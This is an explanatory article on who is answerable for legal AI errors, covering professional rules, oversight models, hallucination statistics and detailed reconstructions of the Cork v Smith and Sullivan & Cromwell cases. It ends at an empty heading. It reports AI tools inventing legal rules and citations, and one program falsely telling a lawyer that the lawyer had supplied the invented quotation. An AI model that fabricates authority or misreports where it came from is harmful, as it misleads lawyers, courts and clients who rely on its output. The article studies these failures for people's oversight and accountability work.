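# Who is answerable when legal AI works with less human oversight

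## Who answers for legal work, and what changes when AI does more of it

Legal AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to research, draft, advise, decide or act in legal matters. Its users include lawyers, judges and people who cannot afford a lawyer. Its tasks range from finding a precedent to answering a law firm's new enquiries unsupervised. Under professional rules, a licensed person takes responsibility for the work, much as with work done by clerks and junior lawyers. That arrangement is old and fairly well understood, but it depends on the licensed person being able to catch mistakes, which is becoming less certain.

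### Licence, signature, supervision

A lawyer needs a licence to practise, and a regulator can suspend or revoke it. The National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (2026) starts from the premise that a licence ties responsibility to a person whom clients can identify and regulators can discipline.

Signing a court paper also makes someone answerable for it. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every paper filed in a federal civil case, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments rest on existing law (or on a serious case for changing it) and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. Honest belief is no defence if a reasonable person would have looked further. In *Business Guides*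 (1991), the Supreme Court applied that objective standard even to a client who signs.

A judge who finds a breach may sanction the lawyer, the firm or the party. In 1989 the Supreme Court read an earlier version of the rule to allow sanctions only against the individual who signed. A judge must now hold the firm jointly responsible unless the circumstances are exceptional. An opponent seeking sanctions must give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, but a judge can also act without a request.

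The best-known use of these powers against AI errors came in 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*. Two lawyers had filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A case, statute or quotation that an AI system invents and presents as real is fabricated authority, often called a hallucination. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) attribute the sanction less to the original mistake than to the lawyers' continuing to vouch for the cases after the judge had questioned whether they existed.

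Conduct rules apply whether or not anything reaches a court. The American Bar Association (ABA) writes Model Rules, which states adopt with their own changes. Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the job reasonably needs, and an official comment adds that lawyers should keep up with the risks of relevant technology. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require partners and supervising lawyers to take reasonable steps to ensure that junior lawyers and non-lawyer staff meet professional standards. In England and Wales, rule 3.2 of the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code for solicitors requires competent and timely service. Rule 3.5 makes solicitors who supervise others accountable for the work done through them and requires them to supervise it effectively. The English wording appears stricter because it makes supervisors accountable for the work itself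 as well as for their efforts to supervise it.

Finally, a client can sue the lawyer for negligence, which Americans call malpractice. The client has to prove that the lawyer fell below the standard of care and that this caused a loss. This is the only one of these routes designed to compensate the client, since sanctions protect the court (and sometimes reimburse the opponent) and discipline protects future clients.

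### How much checking a lawyer owes

The ABA's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI tools, on 29 July 2024. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on a tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent review may breach the duty of competence. The opinion sets no fixed amount of review; what is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large stack of contracts need not reread every contract if she has already tested the tool on a smaller batch and found its summaries accurate. This is a form of sampling review, which means checking a chosen share of the outputs instead of all of them. Managers must also set clear policies on AI use in the firm.

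A lawyer who checks less of the AI's work is still responsible for all of it. The National Law Review quotes the key sentence: "regardless of the level of review the lawyer selects, the lawyer is fully responsible". A lawyer who checks as much as the committee thinks appropriate but misses one bad summary still has to answer for it. Her care would probably help her in a disciplinary or negligence case, because both depend on what was reasonable.

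How far lawyers can trust sampling depends partly on where errors fall. Restrepo and colleagues built a tiny model of a language model, with a single attention head (the component that weighs earlier words when choosing the next one). They assigned a vector to each of four kinds of content: neutral facts, sound law, an unsettled legal question, and fabrication. At each step, the model picks the kind whose vector has the largest dot product with a weighted average of everything so far. On a prompt based on *Mata*, it repeats facts for two steps, produces sound legal analysis for six, and then fabricates. A lawyer who spot-checked only the opening would have found nothing wrong and relaxed. The model illustrates how a late error could arise, but not how often one does, because the researchers chose the vectors themselves and real systems have billions of parameters.

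As of 11 October 2026, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, still listed Opinion 512 as the ABA's text. State bars have since added their own views, which do not all agree. *Artificial Intelligence Use*, the Alabama State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-01, starts from the premise that AI creates no new duties and only puts the old ones in a new setting. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, wants lawyers to treat an AI document as a first-day clerk's draft and audit every line, which rules out checking only a sample.

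California has gone furthest on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps, using tools such as email or document stores, without a prompt for each step. At the request of the state's Supreme Court, a committee rewrote the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to address agents. Lawyers remain responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice and filings. They may not let a system file documents or communicate with a court on its own, and they must provide more oversight when a system has more autonomy. This is guidance, and changes to the conduct rules themselves were still proposals when *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (Dent, 2026) described them. Public comment on the proposals closed on 4 May 2026.

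In February 2026, Oregon's bar addressed the narrower question of whether a law firm may let an autonomous agent deal with prospective clients. Its answer was "Yes, qualified," according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). The qualifications include understanding how the tool works and protecting confidential information. This permission is hard to reconcile with a duty to approve every output, because an agent that answers prospective clients late at night would be of little use if it had to wait for a lawyer to approve each reply.

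### Two withdrawals

Two different groups of people are stepping back from the work, and it helps to keep them apart.

Engineers who build legal AI no longer specify and test each step of its work. In older legal software, such as a program that assembles leases, an engineer wrote each rule, including which clause to insert for each type of tenancy. She could test every branch, and when a lease came out wrong she could find the line responsible. A language model works from patterns in data instead, and the State Bar of California concedes that even the people who create generative AI lack clarity about how it works. With an agent, the engineer no longer fixes the order of the steps either. *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, by Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, describes workflows that companies assemble from models, prompts, internal data and outside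 tools. According to the paper, harm rarely traces back to one defective part, and one agent can treat another's mistake as fact. The maker (the company that builds or supplies the product) still decides what to test, what to connect and what to promise in its advertising.

The other group is the lawyers, who no longer read each output. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case from May 2026 in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft that a lawyer had written with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

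That lawyer had the brief and chose not to read it. With an agent, the firm may make that choice months earlier, when it sets the agent up. Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, says in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that once a product hides the middle steps, even careful people will miss things because they took no part in those steps.

It is tolerable for either the lawyers or the engineers to do less to oversee the AI's work, as long as the other group keeps up its oversight. A lawyer who reads everything can make up for an engineer who cannot explain the output, at least where the error is visible on the page. Thorough testing by the maker can make it reasonable for lawyers to read less closely. Problems arise when the engineers count on the lawyers to catch mistakes and the lawyers assume that the engineers have already caught them.

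Most safeguards on offer keep a human either "in the loop" or "on the loop". For example, a woman might write to a law firm that she was injured at work some time ago and ask whether it is too late to sue. With a human in the loop, the firm's software drafts a reply and a lawyer must approve it before it goes out. With a human on the loop, the software replies by itself while a lawyer monitors the conversations and can step in.

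Suppose the reply gives the wrong deadline. A lawyer in the loop has the wrong date in front of her, but she may still approve it because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. A lawyer on the loop learns of the error only if she happens to open that conversation, perhaps after the real deadline has passed.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that approving an agent's every action defeats the purpose of using one, and that watching overall patterns is too coarse to stop harms that show up only in hindsight. They propose that the person in charge set rules, limits and conditions for calling in a human before the agent starts work, then inspect the logs afterwards and revise the rules. The proposal is philosophical, and they intend it to supplement live oversight.

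### Four things people call an accountability gap

Suppose the woman relies on the wrong date and loses her claim. Broadly, an accountability gap exists when an error does harm and no one who could have prevented it has to explain it, correct it or pay for it. People use the phrase for four different complaints.

Sometimes they mean that nobody is at fault. The maker may have tested its product properly and the firm may have sampled the replies sensibly, without either catching this one. Losses that nobody carelessly caused are not new, and the law often leaves them with the person who suffered them. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever set the agent to work must answer for what it did regardless of fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Answerability here means the duty and the ability to explain what was done and why, so a person can be answerable without deserving blame.

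Others mean that nobody *can* explain what happened. The lawyer never saw the reply, the engineer cannot say why the model produced that date, and the firm may not have kept a record. Courts already face a modest version of this problem. Vaquill (2026) reviewed the 587 American entries involving lawyers in a public database of AI errors and found that 321 listed the tool only as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeal decided in February 2026, the lawyer named two legal research products among her sources, and the court did not determine which had produced the errors.

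A third complaint is that nobody compensates the person harmed. Fining the lawyer does nothing for the woman who lost her claim. She would have to sue for negligence, and the firm might reply that she never became a client. Suing the AI's maker is even less certain to succeed. Restrepo and colleagues find no settled product-liability doctrine for failures of AI legal research, though they note that a New York trial court, in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, allowed claims over algorithmic design to proceed in another setting. Insurance may not help either, because some policies limit cover for AI-related losses.

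Sometimes the complaint is that the wrong person takes the blame. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little power to control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A junior lawyer whose firm tells her to clear hundreds of AI-drafted replies a day would be an example.

Most of the lawyers whom judges have sanctioned over AI errors could have looked up the case before citing it, which takes minutes. Still, the complaint that lawyers alone take the blame has some merit. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025, and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. She did not compare this with the share of all court filings that such firms make, so it does not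 prove that they err more often. But she describes people short of time and support, and she faults the makers of AI tools for marketing that promises more than their disclaimers support. A study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that research products sold to lawyers hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though newer versions may well do better. A lawyer who trusted one of these products should have checked its output, but the company that sold it to her does not usually appear in the sanctions order.

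### The case that there is no gap

Many lawyers think all this is overcomplicated, because the lawyer who signs a document has always been responsible for it and can read it before signing. The Solicitors Journal's *AI in Law* (2026) states the principle that a solicitor can use AI for support but cannot delegate the signature. English regulators have kept their general duties rather than write special rules for AI, and the High Court took a similar approach in its 2025 *Ayinde* ruling on invented citations. In the United States, Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington School of Law, told KIOS that lawyers have to read the cases their tools give them.

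This view has clear advantages. Clients and courts know whom to pursue, nobody can avoid responsibility by blaming the software, and everyone who signs has a reason to check first. It is also not obviously unfair, since partners have long signed work they did not redo. Even Restrepo and colleagues, who want a more demanding standard of technological competence, accept that courts need no new theory to sanction a lawyer for fabrications the lawyer failed to check.

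The defenders are basically right about who gets punished for a bad court filing, but the person punished may not have been able to prevent the error. Artzt and deVadoss propose that oversight should count only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. The Louisiana lawyer easily meets this test. The lawyer monitoring the enquiry software may fail it simply because she has too little time. Punishing her might persuade other firms to hire more monitors, or it might just give them somebody to blame.

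The National Law Review suggests recording approval inside the software, so that a firm can see which lawyer approved an AI draft and when. This would also make approval a deliberate act. But the log would not show whether the lawyer had read the draft, or whether reading it would have been enough to spot a mistake.

The signature is even less of a safeguard when no lawyer is involved. A person who represents herself in federal court signs her own papers and is subject to Rule 11 like anyone else, so she is formally responsible for any errors in them. But she is also the person those errors hurt most, and she may have used a chatbot because she could not afford the lawyer who would have caught them. Outside court there may be no signature at all. When a tenant asks a chatbot whether his landlord can evict him, no licensed lawyer is responsible for the answer.

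### How many cases there are

Figures usually come from the AI Hallucination Cases database, kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris. According to Vaquill, it held 2,184 decisions from around the world on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of 2025.

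Charlotin includes a decision when the court discusses AI use beyond a passing reference and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes a few decisions where someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgment call. Many entries record only a warning rather than a sanction.

Most of the American entries Vaquill counted, 885, were for people representing themselves. Another 587 involved a lawyer, and about 20 were for experts, judges and others. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Of the 587, 116 carried a professional sanction, and only 158 showed a dollar figure above $1. The median of those figures was $3,000 and the largest was just over $110,000, though they mix penalties with the other side's legal fees.

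None of this gives an error rate, which would require knowing how many filings AI helped to write and how many of those contained mistakes that nobody noticed. The UNC Law Library post notes that we see only the cases in which somebody got caught and a court wrote about it. Fabricated cases are also the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can look for the case and fail to find it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counts arguments that subtly hurt the client among AI's mistakes, and a judge has little reason to remark on those. A wrong deadline in a letter or a bad clause in a contract stays out of the database unless it ends up in litigation and a court traces it to AI.

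Even counts of caught errors vary by who compiles them. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal research service Lexis had attached its warning notice to 889 and its rival Westlaw to 797. Charlotin listed 59 British cases that month. The barrister Matthew Lee's own British list reached 100 in late October (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

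The trend is also unclear. In April 2026, Charlotin told KIOS that the rate was still rising. By late October, Keckley (2026) had reported, in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, new research in which the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters. Lawyers may have started checking citations, judges may have stopped writing about every fake one they find, or recent decisions may be slow to reach the people who count them.

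## Cork v Smith: three lawyers and an invented insolvency rule

In *Cork v Smith*, three solicitors at Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, worked on a letter to the court that quoted a nonexistent insolvency rule. The two senior solicitors approved the letter without looking up the rule. Courts that catch a fabricated authority often never learn how it got into the document, but here the firm handed over 59 pages of the junior solicitor's chats with its own AI program.

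In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, the judge, Mullen (2026), reconstructed the events from the chats, internal messages and witness statements. He made no final findings of fact because he heard no cross-examination and had no statement from the junior solicitor, whom he calls Lawyer A.

### The first letter

Cork v Smith began as a routine application to transfer all of Mark Smith's cases in a single court order. Smith, an insolvency practitioner, was moving to a new firm. Nobody opposes such applications, and judges usually decide them from the papers without a hearing.

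The draft order from Pinsent Masons also gave Smith his "release", which would free him from liability for what he had done in each case. The court clearly has the power to do this for companies in administration. Judge Mullen doubted that it could do so for the companies in liquidation, because the Insolvency Act 1986 appears to leave release to the Secretary of State when a court removes a liquidator. On 20 March 2026, the court office emailed the firm to ask what power it was relying on.

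Lawyer A, who had qualified fairly recently, put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The first answer relied on rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules, which deals with opening court files. Lawyer A then asked about rule 12.37, the one named on the application. The program's answer was that rule 12.37(5) expressly allowed release, but that paragraph only restricts who may apply when an outgoing office-holder is an administrator. Lawyer A also asked what was in section 173 of the Act. The reply was that a court decides when a liquidator it has removed gets his release, which is roughly the opposite of the real section.

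Lawyer A then asked for the exact words of rule 12.37(5). The program composed a paragraph in the style of legislation, with sub-paragraphs (a) and (b). It added a warning below that the wording might not be exact and that Lawyer A should check it on legislation.gov.uk.

The same day, Lawyer A emailed the paragraph to Samantha Poulton, the senior associate on the case, and described it as the express power the court was looking for. The email did not mention the AI or the warning. Poulton had once searched the Act for this power and found nothing, but she assumed Lawyer A had found something she had missed, which seemed plausible because courts had granted release in other cases. She told Lawyer A to draft a letter setting out the rule.

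On 30 March, after a holiday, Lawyer A had the program write the letter. Steven Cottee, the partner who supervised both associates, wanted to see it too.

| Time on 30 March | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after noon | Lawyer A sends the draft to Poulton and Cottee, with the invented rule in italics and quotation marks |
| 1.10pm | Cottee replies that the documents look "good to go" |
| 2.00pm | Poulton says she is still checking the letter |
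| 2.10pm | Poulton says the letter is "fine" |
| 2.27pm | Lawyer A asks the program again for the exact wording and gets the same text, with another warning to check it |
| 2.42pm | The program recommends checking the official website, which it says would take a few minutes |
| 2.51pm | Lawyer A sends the letter for filing |

Between 2.27pm and 2.42pm, the program offered to search for the rule but failed to retrieve it. When Lawyer A asked where the quotation had come from, the program answered that Lawyer A had supplied it. Lawyer A had repeated the wording when asking for a draft, but the program had invented it ten days earlier.

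Lawyer A then said the text was more of a paraphrase and asked whether to reword it. The program strongly recommended quoting the real rule after checking it. The other option it gave was to drop the quotation marks and recast the passage as a paraphrase. Lawyer A dropped the quotation marks but kept the italics and the words "provides as follows". Poulton says she did not know about the change.

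Judge Mullen caught the error because he knew that chapter of the rules and was surprised to have missed such a clear power. He looked up the paragraph online and in a textbook, then searched the rules for the quoted phrases. A judge with less experience of insolvency might well have made the order, and there was no opponent to object.

### The second letter

On 14 April, the court office wrote again. It set out the real rule and asked where the firm's wording came from and why the firm had claimed a power that the rule did not contain.

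Lawyer A also put this question to the program. It first answered that the wording was in rule 12.37(8), which was also wrong. When Lawyer A pasted in the whole of rule 12.37, the program correctly answered that the wording did not exist, that the mistake was more serious than a wrong paragraph number, and that the honest response was to admit it and withdraw the claim. The program drafted a reply that did so and relied instead on rule 12.37(1)(e), which lets an applicant ask for other necessary orders.

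Lawyer A asked the program to rephrase the request using the wording of that rule, and remarked "we dont want to mislead". Lawyer A rejected the next draft, which contained an unreserved apology, and then asked why the first letter had cited rule 12.37(5). The program's explanation was that the paragraph mentions office-holders and that liquidators are office-holders. On the evidence, nobody had reasoned that way in March.

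Meanwhile, Poulton asked Lawyer A on Teams where the wording had come from. If it was a summary, she wrote, the letter needed to make that clear. Lawyer A confirmed that it was, and said that was why it had no quotation marks. Poulton replied that the letter should describe a summary conclusion "drawn from X Y and Z" and apologise for the confusion. She apparently meant Lawyer A to fill in the real reasoning. Instead, Lawyer A copied her message into the chat word for word, and the program looked for provisions that could stand in for X, Y and Z.

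The draft came back with an instruction to the lawyers to make sure that the explanation matched what had happened. Poulton checked that the letter described the provisions accurately, but not whether anyone had drawn a conclusion from them. The mention of rule 12.37(5) confused her, but she approved the letter, believing that she was clearing up a misunderstanding. Nobody referred it to Cottee, and the firm sent it on 15 April.

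The program had invented the rule in the first letter but had also given Lawyer A an honest way to correct the mistake. The firm instead told the court that the wording "was not intended as a direct quotation". Judge Mullen could not accept this. The next day, he ordered the writer of the letters and the responsible partner to file witness statements, and asked directly whether AI had generated the text.

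### Who relied on whom

Cottee did not question the rule when he approved the first letter. The judge accepted that a supervisor might expect a qualified solicitor to find words in a proper source before presenting them as a quotation. Poulton relied on Lawyer A for the rule and reviewed the letter only briefly because Cottee had already looked at it.

It is harder to know what Lawyer A was relying on without a statement. Two senior colleagues had approved the draft by 2.10pm, so a further check may have seemed unnecessary. But Lawyer A returned to the question of the exact wording 17 minutes later, which suggests some remaining doubt.

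The letter therefore went out with two approvals even though nobody had checked the rule, and a second reviewer adds little if she approves because the first one did.

The three lawyers also knew different things. Lawyer A had seen every warning. Poulton had good reason to be suspicious, because she had looked for the power before and found nothing, but neither she nor Cottee knew that the text came from an AI program. The invented paragraph passed from the chat to an email and then to a letter without the warnings. The judge thought the letter would probably not have gone out as it did if Lawyer A had explained to the supervisors why the quotation marks were gone.

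Any of the three lawyers could have opened the rule in a minute or two. Mondaq's *Bad Lawyering, Or The Tech's Fault?* quotes Maurice Allen, a recruiter who spent years at large City law firms, as saying that such cases come down to basic quality control because checking is very easy. But supervisors might not think to check. A partner who reviews a junior's letter looks for a misreading or a weak argument, and juniors rarely make up a paragraph of legislation.

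Pinsent Masons had a written AI policy that covered the risk and, on paper, required human oversight three times before the letter reached the court. Clause 5.2.4 requires humans to supervise AI systems. Clause 7.1 makes users responsible for checking output, with a warning that it can look believable yet be entirely fabricated. Clause 7.2 requires an appropriately qualified person to check all client work produced with AI "in the usual way".

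Poulton said she had not known about AI hallucinations, although the policy used the word. Clause 7.2 had a more basic problem, because she and Cottee arguably did check the letter in the usual way, which meant trusting a colleague's quotation.

None of the clauses that Judge Mullen quotes required Lawyer A to tell a supervisor that AI had done the research. The judge thought good supervision should have made clear that Lawyer A had to disclose this and say whether anyone had checked the result. Such a requirement would probably have stopped the first letter, but it would work less well for lawyers who do not realise they have used AI. Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations And Professional Liability* describes an immigration adviser who cited an invented Court of Appeal decision and at first denied using AI. He later accepted that Google's AI-assisted search might have produced it.

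### Ayinde and the duty to check

Judge Mullen applied the standard from the High Court's ruling a year earlier in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), which concerned two other sets of invented citations. Sharp gave the court's judgment after a Hamid hearing, where judges consider whether lawyers have broken their duties to the court.

In the first case, Frederick Ayinde was challenging Haringey council's failure to house him temporarily. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. She denied using AI for her research, but later suggested she might have unknowingly picked up AI summaries from internet searches. In the second case, a man claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank did his own legal research using AI tools, and his solicitor submitted it to the court. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist,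 including one attributed to the judge hearing the case.

Lawyers in these cases had also left the checking to others. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre representing Ayinde, had no practice of checking barristers' citations because it had not occurred to him that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist. When the council complained, Forey drafted a dismissive reply, which Amadigwe approved after asking only for "me" and "I" to become "we". In the bank case, the solicitor relied on his client's research. A barrister who had seen the papers advised against the application but, according to the solicitor's side, did not point out that the citations were fake.

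The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation database and the National Archives' collection of judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty, as she would if a trainee had done the work. This rule covers Cottee and Poulton, who did not use the program themselves.

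A tax tribunal had suggested asking AI tools not to answer when they are unsure, but the High Court did not think this would materially reduce the risk. The evidence from *Cork* is mixed. The program's warnings were justified, and following any of them would have exposed the error. But Lawyer A used the invented rule without acting on them, even though two appeared directly below it.

*Ayinde* also requires heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners, who may never see the document, to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that the lawyers they lead understand and comply with their duties when using AI. The court expects to ask whether they have done so at future Hamid hearings. Regulators had already published plenty of guidance, but the court concluded that guidance alone was not enough.

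A court that receives false material can criticise the lawyer publicly, make the lawyer pay wasted costs or strike out the case. It can also refer the lawyer to a regulator or the police, or start contempt proceedings, which can lead to two years in prison. Lawyers are in contempt only if they know the material is false or don't honestly believe it is true, so carelessness is not enough. Deliberately planting false material to interfere with justice is a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The court's choice depends on factors such as how the material got there, how quickly and truthfully the lawyer explained it, and how much trouble it caused. Public criticism alone will rarely be sufficient.

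In *Ayinde*, the High Court found enough to justify contempt proceedings against Forey but did not start them. She was very junior, and proceedings against her alone could not address possible failings by the people who had trained and supervised her. The court referred her and both solicitors to their regulators. An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

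### What happened to the three solicitors

Judge Mullen accepted that Cottee and Poulton had not intended to mislead him, which ruled out contempt. Both had given frank accounts once they understood how serious the matter was. His judgment serves as a public admonishment of them and of Pinsent Masons. He thought this alone was not enough, but considered it appropriate that the firm had already referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). He imposed no fine. The firm agreed to cover the extra costs of its former clients, who had hired new solicitors and on 8 May obtained most of the order they wanted.

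He was more troubled by Lawyer A. He wrote that the chats after 30 March might be read as an attempt to create a cover story, but he also saw signs of carelessness. Lawyer A had told the program that they did not want to mislead, and had pasted in Poulton's messages apparently without thought. Lawyer A may also have believed the program had some reasoning behind the rule and been trying to find out what it was.

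The judge would have had to invite evidence from Lawyer A to decide between these readings. He thought this disproportionate because the harm was limited and the SRA could investigate. He also declined to spend court time on whether to name Lawyer A, who would have been entitled to respond first. Lawyer A has since identified themself to the SRA. The judge asked the SRA to explore what Lawyer A had checked and whether they honestly believed the two letters.

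As a result, the judgment names the two people who did not know about the AI but not Lawyer A, who did. This is odd but defensible. Cottee and Poulton could have held the letter back until they had read the rule, and solicitors remain accountable for the work of those they supervise. It would also have been unfair to condemn a junior solicitor by name without hearing from them. Still, the court has no explanation from Lawyer A, who knew most about the letters. The firm chose not to submit a statement from Lawyer A, citing Lawyer A's junior status, its duties as an employer and the involvement of the two supervisors, though it offered to arrange one if the court wished.

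The judge gave little attention to the duty on firm leaders. The partner who chairs the firm's Innovation and Change Board wrote to him about the AI pilot and the new safeguards, and the judge accepted that the firm was taking the matter seriously. He did not decide whether its leaders had done enough before the pilot went wrong, and he left any questions about Lawyer A's training to the SRA. His judgment does not name the AI program or its maker.

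The second letter caused most of the trouble. Judge Mullen wrote that if the firm had given the true explanation and apologised properly, he might have taken no further action once it had covered its clients' costs.

### The chats as evidence

Neither Poulton nor Cottee knew that AI was involved, so they could not have given him the true explanation without asking more questions. Julie Herriott, the firm's compliance officer, established AI's involvement from the program's records.

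The transcripts showed the judge that the program had produced the invented wording before Lawyer A used it. They also contained the repeated advice to check and showed where the excuse in the second letter came from. Some passages helped Lawyer A, including the remark about not wanting to mislead. Without the transcripts, the judge would have had little beyond the firm's claim that the quotation was a summary.

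In *Ayinde*, the High Court never established where the five fake cases came from, because Forey's list of cases was missing. She said she had deleted it on the advice of a senior member of her chambers. In the court's view, she had either included the fake cases deliberately or used AI and then untruthfully denied it.

But other records in that case cleared Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal at the law centre. She had sent the dismissive reply to the council and appeared from the documents to have written it. Ayinde then waived legal professional privilege, which keeps lawyer-client communications confidential. The internal emails and notes showed that Hussain had referred every problem to her supervisor or the barrister and had followed instructions. The court found that she was not at fault in any way.

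The chat records show what Lawyer A typed but not what Lawyer A read elsewhere, so such records have limits even when a firm keeps and discloses them. The judge assumed that Lawyer A had not looked up the real rule before sending the first letter, and called this the interpretation most favourable to Lawyer A. Someone who had read the rule could hardly have believed what the letter said.

Regulators may also be unable to obtain the records. Mondaq's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) reports that the High Court ruled in *Carter-Ruck v Solicitors Regulation Authority* that one of the SRA's main investigative powers does not let it compel production of privileged material. If a solicitor's chats with an AI program about a client's case are privileged, the same limit would presumably apply. A firm less open than Pinsent Masons could then withhold such chats when the SRA used that power, unless the client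 waived privilege.

### What the regulator has done since

The SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), to solicitors and firms on 17 August. The SRA had received 42 reports of potential AI misuse in the year to July, according to Legal Cheek's *SRA warns over AI misuse following rise in blunders* (2026). Under the notice, solicitors are accountable for their work however they prepared it, and firms must have effective systems and controls.

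Mondaq's *SRA AI Warning Notice* adds that a firm may have to explain what checks, training and supervision it had before something went wrong. Judge Mullen left that question open about Pinsent Masons. The Law Gazette reported in August that SRA investigations into AI misuse were continuing, and the regulator does not appear to have published a decision on the three solicitors.

The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which can end a solicitor's career, dealt with a more extreme case in its first ruling on false AI citations. Rose (2026) reported in September, in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, that the tribunal had struck off Mr Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer who had used the citations in his own defence. He was already before the tribunal because of a criminal conviction for employing someone who was not allowed to work. Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations Reach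 The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal* explains that the SRA had pointed out the errors and referred him to *Ayinde*. He replied with a correction, also drafted using AI, that contained more false material.

The tribunal said it would have struck Kumar off for this alone, and gave great weight to the fact that he repeated the errors after the SRA had explained them. Pinsent Masons also used AI to write a misleading reply after the court had pointed out an error. But Kumar answered for his own filings, so his case offers little guidance on how to treat a supervisor who approves a junior's work without knowing that AI produced it.

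## Sullivan and Cromwell: a failed review step, and whether the lawyer or the firm is punished

Like Pinsent Masons in *Cork v Smith*, the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell had an AI policy that its lawyers did not follow. Its separate procedure for reviewing legal citations also failed. The firm is among the most profitable in the world, and Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These* (2026) notes that it advises OpenAI on deploying AI safely and ethically.

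### The emergency motion

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell represented the liquidators whom a British Virgin Islands court had put in charge of Prince Global Holdings and its affiliates. American prosecutors accuse the Prince Group's chairman of running compounds in Cambodia where trafficked workers had to defraud people online. On 9 April, the liquidators applied to the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan under Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets foreign liquidators seek help from American courts. They wanted to protect any assets in the United States and demand documents, and they asked for some of this *ex parte*, before the other side could respond.

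Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm acting for 25 of the companies against the liquidators, found the errors when it reviewed the motion. According to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026), the firm told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, learned of this on the evening of Thursday 16 April. He phoned Boies Schiller the next day to thank them and apologise. That Saturday he wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn, and the firm prepared a corrected motion to file the same day.

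Sullivan & Cromwell's letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), ends with a schedule of corrections with 42 entries, some of which fix several things. Half of the entries concern the emergency motion, and the rest concern five other documents. Dietderich wrote that the motion contained AI hallucinations along with errors that seemed at least partly manual, but he did not mark which errors came from AI, so nobody outside the firm can tell how many did.

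Many of the corrections only change a page or volume number, but others matter more. The original motion claimed that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code expressly lets a court grant relief "on an ex parte basis". That subsection deals with when temporary relief ends, and the corrected motion drops the claim. As in *Cork*, the invented wording would have given the court exactly the power the applicants needed.

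The motion also attributed a sentence about vanishing assets to *In re Soundview Elite*. The correction changes the cited volume of the bankruptcy reports from 503 to 543 and appears to recast the quotation as the firm's own description. *Soundview* is a real case, and it was relevant enough that Judge Glenn cited it himself a few days later. A reviewer who searched only for the name would have found the case and might have checked no further.

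Dietderich said that the errors in the five other documents did not appear to come from AI. Above the Law accepts this and blames the fussy rules of legal citation for the mistakes in citing human rights reports. But the corrections to those citations appear to replace the title of a United Nations report and the subtitle of an Amnesty International one, which goes beyond citation style. People misremember titles too, so the firm may well be right, but the only evidence is its own review.

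### A policy, a training course and a second review

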